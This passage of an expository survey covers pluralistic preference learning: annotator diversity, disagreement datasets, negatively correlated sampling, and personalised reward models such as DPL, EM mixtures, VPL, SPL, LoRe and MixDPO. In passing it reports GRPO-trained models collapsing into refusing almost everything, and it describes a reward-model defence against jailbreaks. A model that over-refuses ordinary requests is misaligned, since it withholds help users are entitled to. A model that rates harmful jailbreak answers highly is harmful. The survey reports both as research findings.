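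Coyne recommends different procedures for different questions. The developer may decide on tone, and people with relevant knowledge should judge medical doses. A representative sample of a community should report what that community finds offensive, and the public should have authority over how a model handles political controversy. This leaves open how to weigh the results against each other when, for example, the more accurate answer is also the more offensive one.

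### Who the annotators are

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, a far larger and more varied group than the InstructGPT contractors. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and tried to represent the other regions of the world about equally. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. They then wrote their own prompts, some about their values or something controversial in their community, and rated up to four responses from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good.

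The 8,011 conversations date from late 2023 and involve 21 models that are now obsolete. The survey answers are probably less dated. Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about how important it is for a model to reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

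### How many people judge each prompt

PRISM participants judged responses to their own prompts, so they didn't have to guess what someone else had meant to ask. This removes one source of disagreement, but it also means that no two people judged the same pair. If one participant prefers a religious answer and another a secular one, the difference may come from their prompts rather than their values.

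Asking several annotators about each prompt reveals disagreement, but a few may not be enough. If 10 per cent of people prefer response B and the rest prefer response A, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 73 per cent of the time, and ten will all choose A 35 per cent of the time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Disputed pairs made up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten kinds. Many pairs had more than one cause,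 so the columns below add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
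| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They may be right, but the table doesn't show how many of those preferences are stable. More context might settle the disputes over ambiguous prompts, and testing whether a person's taste for shorter answers lasts would require repeated judgements from that person. Classifying the causes is also partly a matter of interpretation. When three of the researchers independently labelled the same examples, their agreement was just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

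Length and format are among the most common causes of disagreement in both datasets, and whether they matter depends on what annotators represent. According to Coyne, developers are usually free to decide questions of style themselves, though annotators can provide evidence of what customers like. A developer who accepts this could resolve many of the disputes in the table without wronging anyone, but one who wants the model to suit each user would need to preserve the disagreements.

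### How reward models score disputed pairs

Developers often combine several labels for a pair by majority vote before training a reward model, so votes of 3–2 and 5–0 produce the same label. The model's target becomes 1 for any response that more than half the annotators chose, instead of the average probability of choosing that response. This trains the model to make confident predictions about pairs that divided people.

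Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. One version learned to predict the helpfulness scores, from 1 to 5, that HelpSteer2 annotators gave each response. After training on combined labels, its scores for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, and by 0.86 when most called them a tie. The average difference was 1.22 for disputed pairs, and was larger, at 1.34, for pairs where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions.

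The researchers also tested whether a small gap could predict disagreement between people. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing would give 0.5. Reward models that give each response a single score, including two larger ones that were among the best at the time, got between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not help.

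Replacing human annotators with a language model would probably hide disputes too. A model used to compare responses chose a winner in 74 per cent of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73 per cent of those on which they agreed.

### Recording who gave each answer

Collecting several labels per pair can show that annotators disagree, but not whether the same people would disagree again. Finding that out requires a dataset that links each label to the person who gave it. Suppose 60 per cent of labels favour practical steps over time off, and each annotator sees two prompts that pose this choice. If every annotator has a 60 per cent chance of choosing practical steps each time, independently of their other answer, they will make the same choice twice in 52 per cent of cases ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). If 60 per cent of annotators always choose practical steps and the rest always choose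 time off, every annotator will make the same choice twice.

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues gave each participant a pseudonymous code that links their ratings to their survey answers. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally came with only the combined labels, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual labels for their study. A survey profile is a poor substitute for a person's actual choices. The priorities PRISM participants stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response, although Kirk and colleagues caution that the task design may explain part of this.

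### Where the candidate responses come from

Even a large and varied group of annotators can only choose from the responses they see. For example, some users who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular reply. If the model writes only secular replies, the comparisons won't show this difference.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, compared what people choose with what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and showed every participant 20 of them, with four responses to each. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four responses. One was its default answer,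 and the researchers picked the other three by hand to represent two opposite values and a balance between them.

Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions. A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. Each participant's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. In every country most people scored near the middle, but a substantial number fell in each of the four corners of the plane formed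 by the two dimensions. People differed far more within countries than between them.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer leaned to one side or the other of the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' scores leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. To compare models with people, the researchers took the lowest model score in English on each dimension. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least that high on both dimensions.

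The other 59 per cent did not necessarily dislike what the models wrote, because the calculation leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer. These cases were excluded because the default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave one side two of the four options. Participants chose it from 35 per cent of the time in India to 61 per cent in the United States, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. Including these cases shifted people's scores towards self-expression, although many participants in every country still leaned towards survival values.

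Leaving out so many choices also makes individual scores noisy. A typical American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and chose the default answer for more than half of them. That leaves about three choices per dimension, so few that someone choosing at random could score far from the middle. So some of the spread between people is probably random error. The models' scores average over all the prompts, so they would vary less even if the models were as diverse as the people.

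### How many samples it takes

A more direct measure is how often a set of four responses, the usual maximum in preference collection, contains at least one of a given kind. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that, on average across models, a set contained a traditional response 15 per cent of the time and a survival response 30 per cent of the time. If $p$ is the chance that one sample is traditional, and $n$ is the number of samples needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, then

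$$1-(1-p)^4 = 0.15 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.85^{1/4} \approx 0.04, \qquad n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} \approx 74.$$

About 4 per cent of responses are traditional, and it takes about 74 samples to be fairly sure of seeing one. This assumes that the samples are independent and the rate is the same for every prompt. If the rate varies, 74 is too low, because a model may almost never give a traditional answer to some prompts.

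Annotators will not read 74 responses to one prompt. A program could generate that many and show only four, but it would need a way to choose which ones are worth asking about, a problem covered in the later section on exploring when annotators differ. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, but higher temperatures did not consistently widen the range of values in the responses.

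The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are no longer current, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models. Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users and found that different models often gave very similar answers.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Ordinary sampling draws each response independently. If 96 per cent of a model's responses are not traditional, the second response has a 96 per cent chance of not being traditional, whatever the first one was. Negatively correlated sampling generates the responses together, so that including one response makes similar ones less likely.

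Zhang, Milli and colleagues use a short prompt that asks a model to write four responses representing diverse values. The model writes them one after another in a single output, so each depends on the ones before it. Although the prompt does not specify any values, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival response rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Under the same assumptions as before, ordinary sampling would need about 23 responses per set to reach 60 per cent for traditional responses. The models could evidently already write such responses but seldom did so by default.

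To find out whether more varied candidates improve training, the researchers made three datasets from the opening prompts in PRISM. The first used four ordinary samples from Llama 3.3 70B for each prompt. The second used PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3 70B. Instead of human annotators, a judge based on GPT-4o picked the response in each set that best expressed a chosen value, such as traditional values.

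They then tried to steer two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards each of the four values by four methods:

- prompting, which shows the model ten examples of chosen responses;
- supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses;
- DPO, after supervised fine-tuning;
- group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also after supervised fine-tuning, which scores several of the model's responses to a prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average.

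The same judge compared the steered model's responses with the original model's on 608 test prompts. A win rate of 50 per cent means steering made no difference. Each cell below gives the average win rate over the two models and four values, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Method | Ordinary samples, 1 model | Ordinary samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated, 1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
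| Prompting | 50% (40–61) | 52% (49–56) | 60% (43–86) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% (47–57) | 55% (50–61) | 69% (55–78) |
| DPO | 55% (49–68) | 58% (52–63) | 81% (64–96) |
| GRPO | 53% (43–62) | 56% (50–65) | 75% (55–88) |

Negatively correlated samples gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of method, model and value. The exception was prompting the smaller model towards survival values, where the responses from 21 models did better. With DPO, the larger model's win rate for traditional values was 50 per cent with ordinary samples from one model, 53 per cent with responses from 21 models and 82 per cent with negatively correlated samples. Adding more models helped much less than asking one model for variety, presumably because the 21 models tended to write similar responses.

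The researchers used the same judge to label the data and to score the results so that the experiment would measure the effect of the candidates even if the judge sometimes misjudged values. This design suits a comparison of the three datasets, because the judge's errors apply to all of them. But the win rates measure how well each model learned to satisfy the judge, whose labels matched the researchers' own 86 per cent of the time on the traditional dimension and 78 per cent on the survival dimension.

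The comparison is cleaner for DPO than for GRPO because the researchers kept DPO's KL penalty the same across the three datasets. GRPO runs on ordinary samples sometimes collapsed into refusing almost everything, so the researchers often used a larger penalty for them than for runs on the negatively correlated samples. The larger penalty gave those models less freedom to change, which may account for part of the difference.

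Each run also had a single simulated annotator with one consistent aim. The experiment therefore shows that poor candidates can prevent a model from learning even one person's preferences, but it doesn't test datasets that combine comparisons from annotators with different preferences. In such datasets, more varied candidates could also change the pooled ranking, as showing more of $z$ did in the earlier example.

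Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for negatively correlated sampling is weaker than their evidence against ordinary sampling, because they tested negatively correlated sampling on only two dimensions of values. A prompt that asks for diverse values may do little to reveal disagreements about length or format, so someone still has to decide which kinds of variety to ask for.

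### The Community Alignment dataset

The Meta researchers used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. They collected the comparisons in two waves in 2025, 66 per cent of them in languages other than English. They instructed annotators to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or other people might value, which rules out the role that Coyne calls extension.

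Annotators first judged responses to prompts that the researchers supplied, which shows how different people judge the same responses. They then wrote their own prompts, which shows what each person wants to ask. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations, compared with 19 comparisons over 6 conversations in PRISM. Having more comparisons from each person makes it easier to tell stable preferences from random error. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44 per cent of the comparisons. They saw three negatively correlated responses and one default response in the first turn of a conversation, and four negatively correlated responses in later turns.

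The researchers removed more than 350 annotators for poor work. One of their checks showed four responses, only one of which was relevant to the prompt. In one example, the user had asked for an essay, and the other three responses were a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise. This catches people who aren't reading without penalising those with unusual preferences.

Recruiting a representative group was difficult. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the researchers needed to check the written explanations. In India, 69 per cent of the annotators were men. The researchers ran the second wave to recruit more people from underrepresented groups, and they chose a subset of 2,215 annotators who roughly match their countries' populations by age, gender and ethnicity.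 They could not balance it by education, so people with little schooling remain underrepresented.

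## Modelling differences between annotators

Community Alignment links every comparison to the person who made it, but many preference datasets contain only anonymous labels. With anonymous labels, researchers can at best estimate how much people disagree about a response.

### A score with a mean and a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is normal, with a mean $m(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$, here called the spread. If the scores of two responses vary independently, the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

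$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(a)-m(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The network outputs two numbers for each response, and training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, just as for a single reward.

The method needs no information about who gave which label. On HH-RLHF, a dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the model was uncertain about responses on which the two standards conflicted. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this uncertainty to guard against jailbreaks by lowering a response's score as the spread of its predicted scores grew. A harmful answer that rates well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness then loses its advantage, and they report that the reward model preferred such answers much less often. The spread doesn't reveal why the labels vary, because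 random error, missing information and conflicting values all widen it.

Comparisons alone also do not determine the size of the spread. If 60 per cent of annotators choose $a$ over $b$, the means may differ by 0.253 with a combined spread of 1, or by 2.53 with a combined spread of 10, since $\Phi(0.253)$ is about 0.6. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number changes none of the choice probabilities.

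A single multiplier for the whole dataset would do little harm, since it would only change the units. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the formula allows a different multiplier for each prompt. A spread of 2 on the career prompt and 1 on a request for a recipe therefore need not mean that people disagree more about careers. Even within one prompt, two responses with equal means split the votes evenly regardless of their spreads, so a comparison can't distinguish an answer that half the annotators love and half hate from one that everybody finds mediocre.

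Fang and colleagues add absolute judgements to the comparisons. They fix two thresholds of quality, $t_1 < t_2$, and label each response by whether it exceeds each one. These thresholds are the anchors. The probability of exceeding threshold $t_k$ is

$$q_k(a) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(a)-t_k}{s(a)}\right).$$

Writing $z_k$ for $\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ gives two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

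$$s(a) = \frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad m(a) = t_1 + s(a)\,z_1.$$

For example, the thresholds might be 0 and 1. If 84 per cent of judgements place a response above the lower threshold and 50 per cent place it above the upper one, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the mean and the spread are both 1. If the figures for a second response are 98 and 50 per cent, its mean is still about 1 but its spread is only about 0.5. The two responses would tie in a direct comparison, but comparing them with the anchors shows that people agree much more about the second.

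Fang and colleagues train one network with separate output layers for the mean and the variance. The loss has a term for the comparisons and a weighted term for the anchors. The comparison term uses the share of annotators who chose each response instead of the majority's choice. Fang and colleagues report better results than the alternatives on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets with disputed pairs, in reward modelling and in the policies trained afterwards. They also cite a 2025 study by Frick in which a model with a mean and a spread performed about as well as a Bradley–Terry model.

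Their anchor labels may not measure human disagreement, though. They generated the labels automatically by comparing a score from another reward model or a language-model judge with the two thresholds. A single score places a response on one side of each threshold but doesn't show how much people disagree about it. The fitted spread may therefore measure how unpredictable the automatic score is among similar responses. Asking several people whether each response is acceptable or excellent would fit the theory better but would cost more.

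The assumption that scores vary independently can fail as well. Suppose half the annotators value two detailed answers at 2.1 and 2.0, and the other half, who dislike detail, value them at 0.1 and 0. Everyone prefers the first answer, but the formula predicts that only 53 per cent will choose it, because the means differ by 0.1 and both spreads are 1. Even an accurate spread can't show which users want detailed answers.

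### A mixture of reward models

Chakraborty and colleagues learn a separate reward model for each of several groups without anyone having labelled the groups in advance. Let $D_i$ be the comparisons that annotator $i$ made, $\eta_k$ the share of annotators in group $k$, and $r_k$ that group's reward. The probability of the annotator's choices is

$$P(D_i) = \sum_k \eta_k \prod_{(c,d)\in D_i} \sigma\big(r_k(c)-r_k(d)\big),$$

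where $c$ is the chosen response in each pair and $d$ the rejected one. The product is inside the sum because an annotator belongs to the same group for every choice.

If the groups were known, fitting the rewards would be easy, and if the rewards were known, so would finding the groups. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two. The expectation step uses the current rewards to calculate the probability $\gamma_{ik}$ that annotator $i$ belongs to group $k$:

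$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k\, P(D_i \mid r_k)}{\sum_j \eta_j\, P(D_i \mid r_j)}.$$

The maximisation step refits the reward of each group $k$ to all the comparisons, weighting annotator $i$'s loss by $\gamma_{ik}$, and sets $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over annotators.

In a simple example, four annotators each answer four prompts that offer a choice between practical steps and time off. Ana chooses practical steps four times, Ben three times, Chloe once and Dev never. Each group's reward model has only one unknown here, the probability that a member chooses practical steps. The initial guesses for this probability are 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2, and the groups start at equal size.

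In the expectation step, Ana's four choices have probability $0.6^4 = 0.1296$ under group 1 and $0.4^4 = 0.0256$ under group 2, so she belongs to group 1 with probability $0.1296/0.1552$, or 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.69 for Ben, 0.31 for Chloe and 0.16 for Dev. In the maximisation step, group 1 receives $0.84 \times 4 + 0.69 \times 3 + 0.31 \times 1$, or about 5.7, practical choices out of a weighted total of 8. Its probability of making a practical choice therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.72, and group 2's falls from 0.4 to 0.28. Repeating the two steps separates the groups further.

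| Annotator | Practical choices | Probability of group 1, round 1 | Round 2 | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 of 4 | 0.84 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| Ben | 3 of 4 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Chloe | 1 of 4 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Dev | 0 of 4 | 0.16 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

The final probabilities of choosing practical steps are about 0.87 and 0.13, which correspond to reward gaps of 1.9 in opposite directions. A single reward model fitted to the same 16 choices, eight for each side, would learn a gap of zero.

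The outcome of EM depends on the starting guesses. If both groups start at 0.5, every annotator belongs to each group with probability 0.5, and EM never separates the groups. Engineers therefore usually run it from several random starts and keep the best fit. They also have to choose the number of groups.

EM can't recover the groups from one label per annotator, because the likelihood then depends only on the pooled average. Even the simple case of two groups has three unknowns: each group's probability of giving a particular answer, and the size of one group. Each annotator must answer at least three equivalent questions before the distribution of answers across annotators can determine all three unknowns.

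Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tested grouping on real annotators. They used the Reddit TL;DR dataset, which contains workers' choices between summaries of posts and records who made each choice. They first trained GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2021, together with a list of numbers (an embedding) for each of 21 workers. They then split the workers into two groups by the similarity of their embeddings and trained a reward model for each group. This is simpler than alternating between updating the groups and updating the rewards.

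The single reward model identified the preferred summary 52.1 per cent of the time, and the two group models 53.2 and 52.7 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Shashidhar and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and give no error bars, but even with 10,000 test comparisons the standard error would be about half a point. They also don't report the single model's accuracy on each group, so the group whose model scored 53.2 per cent may simply have been easier to predict.

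The groups may not be real. With embeddings of length 8, Shashidhar and colleagues point to seven pairs of workers whose cosine similarity was above 0.7 or below −0.7. Among 21 random vectors of that length, seven or eight such pairs would occur by chance. With embeddings of length 16, which they used to form the groups, the strongest similarities they mention are 0.45 and −0.38, and random vectors would produce stronger ones. A better test would check whether the same workers are grouped together when the training is repeated on different halves of their choices.

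### A hidden variable for each user

Many people don't fit neatly into one of a few groups. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each user $u$ by a hidden vector $z$, which a network infers from a few of the user's earlier choices. The reward becomes $r(x,y,z)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses it to give the choice probability.

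The exact probability of a user's choices $D_u$ requires an average over every possible $z$, which is too expensive to compute. Variational preference learning (VPL) therefore trains an encoder, a network that turns the choices into a normal distribution $q(z \mid D_u)$ over likely values of $z$. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

$$\log P(D_u) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log P(D_u \mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

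where $p(z)$, the prior, is a standard normal distribution. Training maximises the right-hand side. The expectation rewards values of $z$ that explain the user's choices. The divergence charges the encoder for moving away from the prior, so the encoder should do so only when a user's choices justify it.

At each training step, the program picks a user and a few of that user's comparisons. A language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and the encoder combines these lists into a mean and a variance for $z$. The program then samples a $z$, and a second network, the decoder, uses it to score the two responses in another comparison by the same user. The program adjusts both networks to better predict which response the user chose. For a new user, the encoder infers $z$ from answers to between two and eight questions, without further training.

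In the college-admissions example, the pooled reward led the assistant to mention the Pell Grant less often. A student from a low-income family might choose an answer about cheaper colleges over one about campus life, and an answer about part-time work over one about study abroad. If earlier users who made such choices also wanted information on grants, the decoder will score that information highly for this student, without anyone asking about family income. It will score the same information lower for a student who makes the opposite choices. The method works only if some of the questions touch on money, because choices between two essay openings would not distinguish these students.

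Comparisons determine the differences between rewards only relative to the amount of noise in the answers. In practice, Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards were far larger for some values of $z$ than for others, which disrupts the training of a policy that has to serve all of them. They replaced the raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to other responses in the data. This is a Borda score for one user, and it puts every user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

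They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on several qualities. They simulated users who each cared about only one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and removed the pairs on which all the users agreed. With two types of user, a single reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 49.8 per cent of choices and VPL predicted 74.8 per cent. VPL was still more accurate than the single reward model when a quarter of the user's answers to the initial questions were wrong.

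Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can suffer posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every user the same distribution and the decoder's output no longer depends on $z$, leaving a single reward model for all users. This can happen when $z$ improves the predictions only a little, because the objective penalises any divergence from the prior and collapse reduces that penalty to zero. On UltraFeedback with four types of user, VPL collapsed at every divergence weight they tried.

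Their remedy begins with an imaginary user who makes the opposite choice in every pair. In runs that hadn't collapsed, the encoder gave this user a mean for $z$ that was close to the negative of the real user's mean, with the same variance. In collapsed runs neither the mean nor the variance changed. Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) turns the healthy pattern into a training loss. If $\mu$ is the mean, $\ell$ the logarithm of the variance, and the subscript marks the imaginary user, the loss is the average over users of

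$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) \;+\; \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big),$$

where $\cos$ is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between the terms. An encoder that ignores the choices gives both users the same mean and pays the full penalty on the left.

SPL also passes $z$ through a series of learned, reversible steps, so its distribution no longer has to be normal. The part of the encoder's output that reverses when the choices are reversed controls how far each step shifts $z$, and the part that stays the same controls how much the step stretches it. The decoder also adjusts how much it relies on $z$ for each user. All this added less than 2 per cent to the training time.

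The accuracies below come from the two studies' tests on UltraFeedback.

| Study | Base model | Types of user | Single reward | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 4 | 53.5% | 61.5% | – |
| Poddar and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 2 | 47.2% | 76.4% | – |
| Kim and Kim | Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
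| Kim and Kim | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Kim and Kim | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Kim and Kim | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

In Kim and Kim's tests, VPL was no better than a single reward. Collapse explains this in the tests with four types of user but not in those with two, where about 90 per cent of the components of $z$ varied from user to user and accuracy still didn't improve. The vector can vary for reasons unrelated to taste, such as which prompts each user saw. SPL's loss doesn't guarantee that $z$ captures differences in taste either. It ensures that $z$ responds to the user's choices, but if all users prefer accurate answers, an encoder could reverse $z$ for the imaginary user and still give all the real users nearly the same value.

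### Shared features and personal weights

A simpler model describes each response by a short list of features $f(x,y)$, which are the same for everyone, and gives each user a list of weights $w_u$:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u^\top f(x,y), \qquad P_u(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(w_u^\top\big(f(x,a)-f(x,b)\big)\Big).$$

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) propose methods of this kind. In a model with two features, one might measure practical detail and the other emotional support. An accountant who wants a plan would have a large weight on the first, and a nurse who wants sympathy would have a large weight on the second. The mixture model is the special case in which each feature is one group's reward and each user has a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest.

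Training fits the features and all the weights together, using comparisons from many users. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only that user's weights are estimated. This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference in features between the two responses, which is quick and, unlike EM, has no bad local solutions. With five features, a new user adds five numbers to estimate, however large the language model is.

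A small number of comparisons can still mislead. Suppose a user has made three choices, and the chosen response was one unit higher on a single feature each time. A larger weight on that feature always makes those choices more probable, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. Adding a penalty that pulls each user's weight towards the average user's prevents this. If the average is zero and the penalty is $w^2/2$, the best weight is 0.88, and the model gives the same choice a probability of 71 per cent. After 30 identical choices, the weight is 2.4 and the probability is 92 per cent. The penalty therefore keeps predictions for a new user close to those for the average user until the user's choices provide enough evidence of a difference.

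The features limit what the weights can express. If none of the original users cared whether an answer drew on religion, their preferences give the model no signal from which to learn a feature for it, and no choice of weights will represent the preference of a later user who does care. The learned features may also not match recognisable qualities. Multiplying $f$ by any invertible matrix and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged, so a developer shouldn't read a weight as a measure of how much someone values sympathy.

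Preference labels that identify the user are scarce, so *PerSPL* (2026) supplements them with responses that have neither preference labels nor user identities. It uses the same form of reward as LoRe and tests the methods on users from the training data and on new users.

### Differences in strength of preference

Two annotators may agree on which response is better and still differ in how reliably they choose it. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, adapt DPO to this case. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the logarithms of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the chosen and rejected responses. Ordinary DPO predicts the choice with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ and one fixed $\beta$. MixDPO averages over a distribution of $\beta$, which it learns along with the policy:

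$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\Big].$$

Economists have used such averages, called mixed logit models, for decades to study consumer choice. Imai and colleagues tried a log-normal distribution, for which they approximated the inner average with 16 random samples, and a gamma distribution, for which they derived an exact formula.

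Averaging over $\beta$ reduces the influence of surprising labels. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.02 for half the labels and 0.18 for the rest. If the policy strongly favours the rejected response, with $\Delta = -20$, the loss on that pair is 2.13 for ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.54 for MixDPO. MixDPO's gradient with respect to $\Delta$ is also only a quarter as large, because a label that contradicts a large gap most likely came from someone with a weak preference.

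Imai and colleagues argue that this protects strong but uncommon preferences, but the example suggests that it could also do the reverse. A minority annotator's firm choice contradicts the gap that the policy has learned from the majority, so the loss treats it as a weak preference in the majority's direction. Since $\beta$ is always positive, $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is on the same side of one half for every annotator, and the model can't represent two groups with opposite preferences. The loss also doesn't link the labels that one person gave. The comparisons don't determine the average strength either, because doubling every $\beta$ and halving every $\Delta$ gives the same loss.

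Imai and colleagues report better results than ordinary DPO on two older, small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B, including an 11.2-point gain in overall performance for Pythia. On PRISM, the average margin between preferred and rejected responses, measured as a difference in log-probability, rose when they weighted demographic subgroups equally and stayed about the same when they weighted comparisons equally. A larger margin for a subgroup doesn't establish that the policy satisfies more of its members' choices, because the margin can grow when the policy further separates responses it already ranked correctly.

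### How much personalised models gain

The large gains for personalised models come mostly from tests designed to contain a lot of disagreement. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which their simulated users agreed, so a single reward could learn almost nothing. Kim and Kim also simulated their users, with the same types of user and the same source of data, but their single reward scored 12 points higher with two types, so the two tests were evidently not equivalent. Their result is the clearest sign that a personalised model may only match an ordinary one. SPL's gain of four to five points with four types is the best evidence here that a better method can do more than that.

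On ordinary data, even a perfect personalised model would gain less. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators have one taste, 30 per cent have the opposite taste, and taste decides 30 per cent of the pairs. A perfect single reward model agrees with the majority on every pair and with the minority on 70 per cent of pairs, for an overall accuracy of 91 per cent. Personalisation can therefore add at most nine points, and errors in estimating each user's preferences from a few labels could easily cancel this gain. But the whole gain goes to the minority, for whom the model's accuracy could rise by 30 points, most of which would not show in the overall figure.

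Differences in base model complicate comparisons between methods. *PerSPL* runs VPL and another personalised method, PAL, on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, as in their released code. The single-reward baseline and LoRe instead share a set of precomputed features, with 4,096 numbers per response. If LoRe beats VPL, the features may explain part of the difference. The comparison between *PerSPL* and LoRe is fairer because both use the same features and form of reward.

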